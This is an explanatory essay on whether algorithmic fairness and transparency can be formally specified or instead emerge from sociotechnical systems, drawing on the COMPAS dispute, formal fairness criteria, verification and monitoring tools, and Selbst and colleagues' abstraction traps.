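# Can Fairness and Transparency Be Formally Specified, or Do They Emerge from Sociotechnical Systems?

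## What it means to specify fairness or transparency, and what it means for them to emerge

Courts, employers, lenders and public agencies use software to score, rank and sort people, and lawmakers in many countries want the resulting decisions to be fair and transparent. Some researchers treat fairness and transparency as properties that an engineer can define exactly, build into a system and test. Others hold that they are properties of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software behind a decision, so no definition applied to the software can secure them. Statisticians and psychologists had already argued over rival definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but then largely dropped the subject. It came back in 2016 with a dispute about a tool used in American courts.

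### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. In Broward County, Florida, pretrial staff went through a survey of more than 130 questions with each defendant soon after arrest, and the software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out.

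In *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica accused the COMPAS tool of racial bias. A companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, kept the defendants whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, so a false positive is a defendant with a medium or high score who did not reoffend. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45%) were false positives, compared with 349 (23%) of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28% of Black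 defendants.

Northpointe answered that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. By the newsroom's own counts, 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with such scores. This roughly supports the company's claim if "accurate" means that a medium or high score predicts reoffending equally well for both groups. The company called the gap in false positives "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. An academic rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, supported the company and attributed the finding of bias to faulty statistics and data analysis.

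In its reply, ProPublica granted that a group with more arrests will have more high scores, but did not think this explained everything. The software had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, while 51% of Black defendants went on to reoffend. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. ProPublica also quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. A recent retelling, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things. That is a reasonable conclusion about the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle which of the two quantities, if either, measures fairness.

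The data did contain a serious error, but correcting it does not remove the disparity. The reporters' records ran to the end of March 2016, so they could follow a person for two years only if the county had scored that person by 1 April 2014. They dropped the people with later scores who had not reoffended and kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that this left 998 too many reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates stay the same because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. The share of high-risk predictions that were correct, which was Northpointe's preferred measure, does depend on how many reoffenders are in the file, so the figures of 63% and 59% are too high.

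### The main fairness criteria

A formal specification states a required property precisely enough that someone can check whether a system has it. A fairness criterion is a formal condition on decisions or predictions that its supporters offer as a definition of fairness, or at least a sign of it. The criteria that matter most here are easiest to compare using a small made-up example.

Two groups of job applicants, A and B, have 1,000 members each. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified for the job, and in group B, 200 are. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the trait in question, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. In both groups, a screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

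| Measure | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires the two to be equal | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | none | |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 | none | |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 160 | none | |
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | demographic parity | no |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | equal error rates | yes |
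| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | equal error rates | yes |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | predictive parity, calibration | no |
| Rejected applicants who are qualified | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) | calibration | no |

To state the criteria exactly, let G be a person's group, Y whether they are actually qualified (1 if so, 0 if not), D the decision (1 if selected, 0 if not) and S the score used to make the decision. Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected.

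Demographic parity requires that P(D = 1 | G) be the same for both groups. It does not depend on Y, so it can hold even if the tool picks people at random. Here it fails because the selection rates are 50% and 32%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. For group B, this is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

The equal error rates criterion requires that the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), and the false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G), each be equal across groups. The tool satisfies this criterion exactly. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection regardless of group.

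Predictive parity conditions on the decision rather than on whether the person is actually qualified, and requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) to be the same in each group. Of the people on the tool's list, 80% are qualified in group A and 50% in group B, so the tool does not meet the criterion.

Calibration extends this idea to every score a tool can give, by requiring P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) to be the same in both groups for each value s. The invented tool has in effect only two scores, "select" and "reject", and neither corresponds to the same probability that Y = 1 in both groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* observes that without calibration, a judge would in practice have to read "high risk" differently for a Black defendant and a white one.

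COMPAS is nearly the opposite of the invented tool. It came close to predictive parity but fell far short of equal error rates, and the debate it set off soon led to proofs that some of these criteria conflict when base rates differ. The two cases also differ in which error harms the person being assessed. A false negative harms a job applicant by denying them a benefit, while a false positive harms a defendant because a high risk score is a burden. The formulas don't include this distinction, so anyone who applies them has to decide which errors are harmful.

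The four-fifths rule is a well-known official standard in the United States that is related to demographic parity. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage (EEOC, 2024). Group B's ratio of 0.64 is well below that threshold.

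The threshold has exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. Even when there is adverse impact, an employer may keep the procedure after validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. So the guidelines contain a formal specification, but they use it to decide which employers must answer further questions.

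Its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The commission has since approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a 9 December news item from the human resources association. The commission said, in a statement quoted by the National Law Review, that this would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Anyone can still compute the impact ratio, which is simple arithmetic.

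### Stating, checking and securing a property

People who argue about whether fairness can be "specified" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that we can define fairness, that we can check whether a system is fair, or that we can achieve fairness in practice. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others.

Stating a criterion is the easiest part of specification. Each criterion above fits on one line, and nobody disputes what it requires, but people do dispute whether it defines fairness. The handbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can agree on them in the abstract and still disagree about how to put them into practice. Someone can understand exactly what equal error rates require and still reject them as a definition of fairness.

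Checking a fairness specification requires data, and producing that data requires decisions. The COMPAS reporters could observe only arrests, not crimes, so their "reoffenders" were people the police had booked. They also had to choose which risk scores counted as a prediction of reoffending. When they counted only high scores, rather than both medium and high ones, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly predicted to reoffend, instead of about twice as likely. Wrongly entered names and birth dates caused errors in some matches, 3.75% of them in a random sample of 400. Despite their care, the reporters also made an error in selecting cases, which Barenstein later noticed.

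Some criteria are also much harder to check than others. An employer learns how the people it hires turn out but usually learns nothing about the people it rejects. It then can't calculate the false negative rate in the table, which requires the number of qualified applicants among the rejected. The selection rate requires only the numbers of applicants and hires, which is probably a large part of why the four-fifths rule appeals to regulators. The guidelines tell employers to keep records of impact by race, sex and ethnic group. If those records are missing and the employer has fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may draw an adverse inference.

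Securing fairness or transparency means that the people affected actually get it, and software is only one of the causes. This point is central to *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019), which considers a risk tool guaranteed to keep racial disparity below a given figure if a court uses certain thresholds. Judges, however, follow such tools inconsistently. Some defer to them, some ignore them, and some depart from them more readily for one kind of defendant than for another. The guarantee covers only the tool's recommendations, so it may not hold for the rulings defendants receive.

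The slippage can be large. Suppose a hiring manager reviews the tool's list of the invented applicants, accepts everyone from group A, and rejects a quarter of those from group B regardless of their qualifications. The tool had already missed 40 of the 200 qualified applicants in group B, and the manager now removes 40 of the other 160. The false negative rate for group B rises from 20% to 40%, while group A's stays at 20%. A bias audit, which tests a system's outputs against one or more fairness criteria, would still find equal error rates if the auditor looked only at the tool.

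### Sociotechnical systems and emergence

The tool and the manager make up a small sociotechnical system, a set of people, institutions and technical components that produce an outcome together. The term comes from research on British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, published a study of pits that had switched to the mechanised "longwall" method. Under the older method, a small group of miners did the whole job on its own stretch of coal and set its own pace. The new conveyors and cutters divided the work by shift. One shift cut, another loaded and a third moved the equipment forward, so a delay on one shift disrupted the next. The results were disappointing despite the better machinery, and Trist and Bamforth traced the problem to the fit between the equipment and the social organisation of the work. Over the following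 decade Trist and a colleague, Fred Emery, developed the idea of a "socio-technical system" and advised engineers and managers to design the equipment and the organisation of work jointly.

Scholars in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other, use the word "sociotechnical" more loosely, for any system with technical and social components. Selbst and colleagues brought this usage to the debate on fair machine learning and argued that calling a tool fair by itself is a category error.

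People who say that fairness "emerges" from such a system borrow a term from philosophy. An emergent property of a whole arises from how its parts interact and cannot be identified by examining any part alone. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. A property is weakly emergent if someone with a full model of the system, including its parts, their starting state and how they affect each other, could derive it. In Mark Bedau's standard account from 1997, the only way to derive it may be to simulate the system step by step. A property is strongly emergent if it would not follow even from a complete model of that kind. David Chalmers, who set out the contrast in 2006, thought that consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence.

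The 40% false negative rate for group B is a very simple example of weak emergence. An auditor can't find it by studying only the tool or only the manager, because the loss of qualified applicants depends on both whom the tool rejects and what the manager then decides. With the facts about both, the auditor can calculate the rate in two lines of arithmetic. Real institutions are harder to model because managers change their habits as they come to trust or distrust a tool, and applicants rewrite their applications once they learn what it rewards. A model that included all this might be impossible to build in practice, but only because of cost and gaps in our knowledge, so the false negative rate would still be weakly emergent.

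A weakly emergent property can therefore be formally specified, provided that the definition applies to the whole system, so the two halves of the title's question are compatible. For example, "Among qualified applicants, the share who end up without an offer must be the same in both groups" is a formal specification. An auditor with some way to tell who was qualified could check it against final hiring decisions without examining the software. The 1978 guidelines took a similar approach, called the "bottom line", in which agencies looked first at the total selection process. If that process showed no adverse impact, they would not usually expect the employer to examine the separate tests and interviews within it. Otherwise, the employer had to evaluate each component. Selbst and colleagues also write that fairness can again be analysed as an end-to-end property once the analyst includes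 human decisions within the system's boundary.

If fairness is weakly emergent, a clean audit of one component does not show that the result is fair. Someone who believes in formal definitions can accept this and ask for a larger audit. Strong emergence would be a far more serious obstacle, because even a perfect model of the court or company would not show whether its decisions were fair, but little in the debate seems to require it. Critics who say that no formula could capture fairness usually argue that the concept is contested and depends on context, which is a claim about meaning. Even someone who could predict every decision an institution will make would still have to judge whether those decisions were fair. Because prediction and judgement can fail separately, it helps to reserve the word "emergent" for failures of prediction.

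Transparency, too, has two meanings. Transparency as disclosure means releasing specified information about a system, whether or not anyone understands or uses it. Transparency as understanding means that a particular person, such as the decision subject (the person whom the decision concerns), understands how the system affects a decision well enough to act on it.

Northpointe provided some disclosure but little understanding. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the company disclosed that its formula drew on factors such as education and employment, among 137 questions, but kept the calculations proprietary, and that defendants could rarely find out the basis for their scores. A regulator can specify disclosure as a list of items and check whether each has appeared. Understanding depends on both the document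 and the reader, including what the reader already knows, how much time they have, and whether a lawyer is available to help. It is weakly emergent because it is a property of the document and reader together, and it can also be formally specified at that level. For example, a rule might require that nine in ten rejected applicants be able to name the main reason for their rejection, and an inspector would check this by asking them.

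## The case for formal definitions of fairness

Nobody can check whether an employer has kept a promise to treat every applicant fairly. The employer and a rejected applicant may sincerely disagree about it because they mean different things by "fairly". Suppose the employer instead promises that qualified men and qualified women will have the same chance of an offer, to within five percentage points. A court or a union with the right records can then check whether the employer kept that promise. Supporters of formal definitions think that a demand for fairness must be roughly this precise before anyone can test or enforce it.

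### Why write fairness down

Nobody can automate a decision without making some choice about fairness. Any hiring tool with a cut-off score has a selection rate and two error rates for each group, and the designer's choices affect these figures whether or not the designer looks at them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Kannan, 2023) explains that a learning algorithm looks for a fairly simple rule that fits past examples, since a rule that copied all their quirks would only memorise them, and that simple rules make mistakes on all but the easiest tasks. Someone has to decide how those mistakes may be distributed across groups, and Kannan argues that people need a mathematical definition of fairness to reason about whether the mistakes are discriminatory. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* adds that, without a formal theory of bias, defenders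 of a tool can excuse it on contrived grounds, while its critics can insist on measures of fairness that contradict one another.

Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a broader argument of this kind in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). One role they describe for computing is "formalizer". Before an agency can automate a decision, it has to state the inputs and the goal, which officials using their own discretion can leave vague. Once a county has written down that its tool predicts missed court dates, for instance, a defence lawyer can ask why the county doesn't predict which defendants would turn up if sent a reminder. Abebe and colleagues accept the criticism that much technical work takes unjust arrangements as given. They claim only that formalising a problem can help even people who want to change those arrangements, and they warn that it also affects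 which solutions people consider.

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* because they thought technical remedies could work alongside better laws and regulations, Kearns said in a 2019 interview with the Carnegie Council. A learning algorithm is optimized for the goal its designer sets, so if that goal is accuracy alone, nothing prevents it from learning an unfair rule that happens to be accurate. Kearns and Roth want designers to add fairness as an explicit constraint and then plot how much accuracy the algorithm loses at each level of fairness. People still have to choose a point on that curve, but they can see the tradeoff when they do.

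A written definition can also be flawed, as in what Kearns and Roth call "fairness gerrymandering". For example, a tool might choose from 400 applicants, with 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If it selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else, it selects half of each sex and half of each race. It satisfies demographic parity for sex and for race, yet it rejects every Black woman. Because the definition is explicit, a critic can find this gap by arithmetic and propose a stricter version that covers combinations of groups.

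Kleinberg, with Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, compared algorithms with human decision-makers in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). The law forbids discrimination, but a plaintiff often struggles to prove it because a manager can usually find a respectable reason for turning someone down, and may even believe it. An investigator can rerun a program thousands of times with the applicant's race changed, which is impossible with a manager's decision. The investigator can also ask which outcome the designers trained the program to predict, which inputs they allowed and which past cases they used. Kleinberg and colleagues would look for discrimination in these design decisions because they think humans make most of their choices there.

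Proponents of this argument say that the benefits don't come automatically and that the law would have to require organisations to keep the relevant records and open them to examination. ProPublica's reporters had only partial access to COMPAS. They could calculate error rates because the county had stored a number for each defendant, but they couldn't inspect the formula. A judge's private impression would not have given them such a number. Some evidence suggests that automated rules can also do better than the people they replace. Gates, Perry and Zorn found in 2002 that automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting. That study is old and covers one task, so it doesn't show that other tools will compare as well.

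### Individual and counterfactual fairness

The criteria in the COMPAS dispute all compare groups, and a tool can satisfy such a criterion while treating individuals badly. A lender that dislikes a minority could offer loans to minority applicants at the same rate as to everyone else, but pick the applicants least likely to repay. It would satisfy demographic parity, and the defaults would later give it an excuse to stop lending to the minority. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses cases like this to argue for a definition that protects individuals by requiring a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly.

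In symbols, individual fairness requires that for every two people x and y

dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and M(x) is x's probabilities. The left side measures how far apart the two people's chances are, and the right side measures how different the people are for this decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the left side can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 on the right-side measure and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second must have a 60% to 80% chance.

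A strict cut-off score breaks this rule. Two applicants who differ by 0.01 may fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, where one is certain to get a loan and the other has no chance. The lender has to use some randomness near the cut-off so that the probability of a loan falls gradually. Many procedures satisfy the inequality, including the useless one that gives everyone the same chance, and the lender may choose whichever suits its business best. Dwork and colleagues showed that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, can find the best one efficiently.

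The inequality does not specify who counts as similar to whom, so someone has to supply the measure d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They also considered asking a panel of experts to judge selected pairs of people, with as few questions as possible because experts are expensive. They call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. In its defence, they argue that institutions already use such measures, such as credit scores, and that publishing a measure lets people dispute and refine it.

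The choice of similarity measure can determine whether two groups are selected at similar rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the measure places the two groups close together overall. If the measure relies on exam results and one group went to worse schools, the rule allows a large gap in selection rates. For those who find this gap unacceptable, they offer a modified procedure that forces the selection rates together. It still requires similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes that requirement between groups.

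The rule is difficult to apply even when a right measure exists. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a designer who knows the measure only for a sample of pairs. No method can then guarantee the inequality for every pair in the population, so the paper proposes a weaker guarantee that protects similar subgroups on average.

Counterfactual fairness starts from a different question, which is whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva defined it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For a member of group B with characteristics x, it requires

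P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = B),

where D_A is the decision this person would have received as a member of group A and D_B is the one they receive as a member of B. Changing the group also changes everything that group membership causes. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but a member of that race would probably have had a different car, and so a lower premium, if they had belonged to another.

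Checking this requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about what causes what, and data alone can rarely settle which model is right. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) test one less demanding version, which forbids group membership from affecting a decision directly but allows it to do so through a factor that someone has judged relevant to the job, such as a degree. Supporters of formal definitions want people to argue openly about questions such as whether a degree should count.

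### Proving that a program is fair

Programmers have long used mathematical proof to show that a program will never, for example, divide by zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) proposed doing the same for fairness. The method needs a decision program, a model of the population it will be used on and a precisely defined fairness property. A tool called FairSquare then tries to prove or disprove that the program has that property for that population.

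Their example is a small hiring program. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five, so a graduate of the 12th-ranked college needs more than seven years. The program has no information about ethnicity. In the population model, applicants have 10 years of experience on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average college rank is 25 for most applicants and 30 for members of a minority, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The property is

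P(hired | minority) / P(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε,

which is close to the four-fifths rule if ε is 0.2.

To calculate each probability, FairSquare treats an applicant as a point in a space with one dimension for each characteristic. The minority applicants whom the program would hire occupy a region of that space, and the tool must calculate how much of the population lies inside it. The region's shape makes this difficult to do directly, so FairSquare packs it with non-overlapping boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound. Packing the space outside the region in the same way gives an upper bound, and the tool adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to determine whether the program meets the fairness definition. Others can check the result using the boxes, without rerunning the search.

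In the example, the program hires about 9.0% of minority applicants and 18.6% of everyone else. The ratio is 0.48, so the program fails demographic parity by a wide margin even though it ignores ethnicity. Demographic parity compares group rates, so no single applicant is a counterexample, and Albarghouthi and colleagues concede that a tool may struggle to explain such a result to a person. A violation of individual fairness can be shown with one pair of similar people who get different outcomes. Ruling out such violations is harder than for demographic parity, however, because the proof has to compare two runs of the program for every pair of similar people.

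FairSquare could handle only very small models. The largest neural network in its benchmark had 37 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while networks in practical use already had millions. VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, handles larger models by giving up certainty. It draws random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them, and keeps a running estimate of the rates and a bound on how wrong that estimate might be. It stops once the chance of a wrong verdict is below a limit the user sets. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so a vendor could let an auditor test the classifier without handing over its code.

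Bastani and colleagues tried VeriFair on a network that recognises sketches of dogs, paired with a second network that generates such sketches in the style of people from the United States or from elsewhere. The two networks had about 16 million parameters between them. To pass, the recogniser had to find dogs in the foreign sketches at least 85% as often as in the American ones. With the permitted chance of error set to one in ten billion, VeriFair needed about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches. The real ratio was about 59%, so the recogniser failed. The method has trouble only when the real ratio is very close to the threshold. When the researchers moved the threshold to almost exactly the real ratio, the tool ran for 96 hours without producing a result.

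In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) used exact geometry to compute the full set of inputs that a network accepts for each group. They then measured where the two sets differ, weighting each difference by how common such people are. This estimates how many people would receive a different decision if only the network's input for race or sex changed. They trained their own networks on standard data sets, including the COMPAS records, and found many such people. One remedy they tried was retraining with extra examples for the cases where the decision flipped. Their training methods cut unfairness by 65.4% on average and lowered a common measure of accuracy by less than 1%.

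The method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 11 numerical inputs, each divided into ten intervals, the tool would have to examine 100 billion cells. The method also changes only the race input, so it misses how race influences the other inputs, which counterfactual fairness tries to capture. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares how many people it accepts in each.

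### Building the constraint into training

All these tools examine a finished model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, wanted the training procedure itself to refuse to produce an unfair one. They named their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a quantity g that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and picks a small probability δ. A Seldonian algorithm a must then satisfy

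Pr(g(a(data)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

which means that the chance of its returning an unacceptable model is at most δ.

The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to choose a promising model and the second part to test it, because a model nearly always looks better on the data that helped to select it. If a standard statistical test shows with enough confidence that g is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". This can happen when there is too little data, or when no model can satisfy all of the user's fairness criteria together.

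Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. *AI Safety*, an account on the University of Massachusetts site, puts the gap between the average errors at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. An admissions office that relied on such predictions would have favoured men. The researchers then required the gap to be at most 0.05 with 95% probability. Two versions of their algorithm met the requirement, and neither returned "no solution found" in any trial.

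In a second experiment, the Seldonian algorithm predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0, subject to one of five fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equal error rates. It satisfied all five. Two other fair-classification methods each violated at least one, and they always returned a model, however little data they had, whereas the Seldonian algorithm did not. Thomas and colleagues presented the results as a proof of principle and did not recommend using these particular models. The guarantee also depends on future students resembling past ones. Users must still choose the criterion, and they might want equal average predictions for men and women, which differs from equal average errors whenever the two groups' actual average grades differ.

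### Monitoring systems in use

Proving a large system fair in advance is still often impractical, because realistic systems contain complex learned components and accept a vast range of inputs. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* and propose checking decisions as the system makes them. Such a monitor needs no population model because it counts real people.

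Their newer tool, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) describe in *FairMon*, lets a user write a criterion almost as it appears in a textbook. The line

`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

raises an alarm whenever the selection rates of group g and everyone else differ by more than ε. The researchers ran the tool on the COMPAS data with a rule that compares true positive rates, the shares of reoffenders whom the software had rated high risk. The rule took 13 lines, compared with 30 in their earlier system. The monitor drew the two rates over time and marked the periods in which they were too far apart.

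The researchers also connected FairMon to a European Union database in which very large online platforms must explain their decisions to remove or restrict content. The tool compared the Google Play Store's rate of automated moderation across languages in December 2025. The rate stayed above 90% for Italian and English. For German it varied widely and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%. An outsider can now monitor a formal measure on a major platform, although the measure alone is little evidence of whether the platform is fair. The researchers suspect that staffing affects the quality of moderation, but the database doesn't show whether German users were better or worse off for having more human reviewers.

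Monitoring detects unfairness only after people have received the unfair decisions, a delay that proof in advance avoids. A monitor can compare selection rates immediately, but it can't count a defendant as a false positive until two years have passed without a new arrest. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) mentions related software from the same researchers that intervenes earlier, altering a system's decisions as it runs to keep it within a fairness limit.

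### What a proof depends on

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, answers no in her chapter "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?", part of the 2026 collection *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The book's editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, report in their introduction that she thinks fair algorithms are a morally important aim that nobody can fully achieve, even in principle, and that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". They group her with the sceptics, alongside Arvind Narayanan, who asks whether algorithms are the right thing to call fair.

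Mitchell's conclusion is an argument against selling a tool as simply "fair". It is a weaker objection to the work on verification, whose claims are narrower. FairSquare and VeriFair check whether a program meets one condition, within a stated tolerance, for one population. Someone who agrees with Mitchell could still want to know that the hiring program above selects minority applicants at half the rate of others.

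A more awkward problem for verification is that the result depends on the population assumed. Bastani and colleagues tested 13 classifiers against three models of the same population. All 13 satisfied demographic parity when the model treated people's characteristics as unrelated, but seven of them failed under each of the two models that allowed characteristics to be related. A company that could choose its own population model could therefore obtain a valid proof that gave the public very little information.

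Defenders reply that the assumption is at least written down, so others can test it. In the hiring example, the verdict depends on a five-place gap in average college rank. With a gap of one place, the ratio would be about 0.88 and the same program would pass. A regulator could check which figure is right against real applications. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested that a government agency publish the population model, perhaps using census data, so that employers couldn't pick a convenient one. Bastani and colleagues noted that their tool can also run without a model, on real people as they arrive, though with the same delay as any other monitor.

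The reply is a good one for criteria that use only visible facts, such as who applied and whom the employer hired. But a census describes the whole population, and the people who apply for a given job may be quite different. The reply is weaker for equal error rates, where the model also needs an assumption about how many people in each group are qualified. An employer could test that assumption only by hiring some of the applicants it would normally reject, perhaps at random, and seeing how they did.

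## The case that fairness belongs to the whole decision system

Suppose a regulator has an accurate population model and a valid proof that a hiring program meets its fairness criterion. The proof covers the program's recommendations, but not who hears about the job, whether managers follow the recommendations, or whether a rejected applicant can get a mistake corrected. Researchers who locate fairness in the whole decision system can accept the proof but object that it applies to the program rather than to that system.

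### The abstraction error

The best-known version of this argument comes from Selbst and colleagues, who had themselves worked on fair machine learning. They start from abstraction, a habit that computer science students learn in their first course. A programmer describes a component by its inputs and outputs and ignores what is inside it, where the inputs came from and what people do with the outputs. Most research on fair machine learning draws such a box around a model and its data, then defines fairness as a relation between what goes in and what comes out. The argument against doing so has four steps:

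1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice.
2. A predictive tool is only one part of such a system.
3. How the system treats people also depends on its other parts, such as judges, managers and rules of appeal.
4. Therefore, anyone who calls the tool fair apart from its setting makes an "abstraction error", because they credit a part with a property of the whole.

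Few people would deny that a tool is part of a larger system or that the other parts matter. The argument therefore depends mostly on its opening premise, which is easier to dispute because someone might think that both courts and their tools can be fair or unfair.

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that lead designers into this error.

| Trap | What the designer fails to do | Case |
|---|---|---|
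| Framing | Model the whole system that the fairness requirement applies to | A risk tool produces a score, but the defendant's fate is release, bail or detention, which a judge decides. |
| Portability | Check that a tool built for one setting suits another | A developer reuses an algorithm for predicting good hires, along with its fairness definition, to assess defendants. |
| Formalism | Account for the full meaning of fairness | Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. |
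| Ripple effect | Anticipate how a tool will change the people around it | Defendants who suspect that a questionnaire counts their friends' arrests against them have a reason to lie. |
| Solutionism | Ask whether the problem needs technology at all | A county that releases everyone charged with a non-violent crime needs no risk scores for them. |

The framing trap can affect even the measurement of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the assumption behind trade-off curves like Kearns and Roth's that accuracy and fairness inherently conflict. Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with the labels in past data. If lenders used to label qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that correctly classifies those applicants as creditworthy won't match the labels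 and will score as less accurate. The apparent trade-off then comes from the lenders' past conduct. Other such trade-offs may be real, but a designer who looks only at the data can't tell which.

Selbst and colleagues connect the formalism trap to three features of fairness that they think a formula leaves out. Fairness is partly procedural, so how someone reaches a decision matters as well as the result. It depends on context, because one must know a society to tell which distinctions are wrongful there. It is also politically contested, so a designer who fixes one definition in code takes a side. They don't reject mathematics, and they accept that different formal definitions may solve different groups' problems. They worry that researchers will agree that fairness is a mathematical property, build it into a system, and declare the problem solved. They call this "rhetorical closure", a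 term from the sociology of technology.

The argument about ripple effects relies on studies of earlier technologies. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, the sociologist Steve Barley found that radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing power struggle. Risk scores might similarly shift the balance of power between judges and other court staff. They might also change the purpose of sentencing. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, and the purpose it relates to may start to outweigh the rest. These warnings are plausible, but they are not based on measurements of what courts did.

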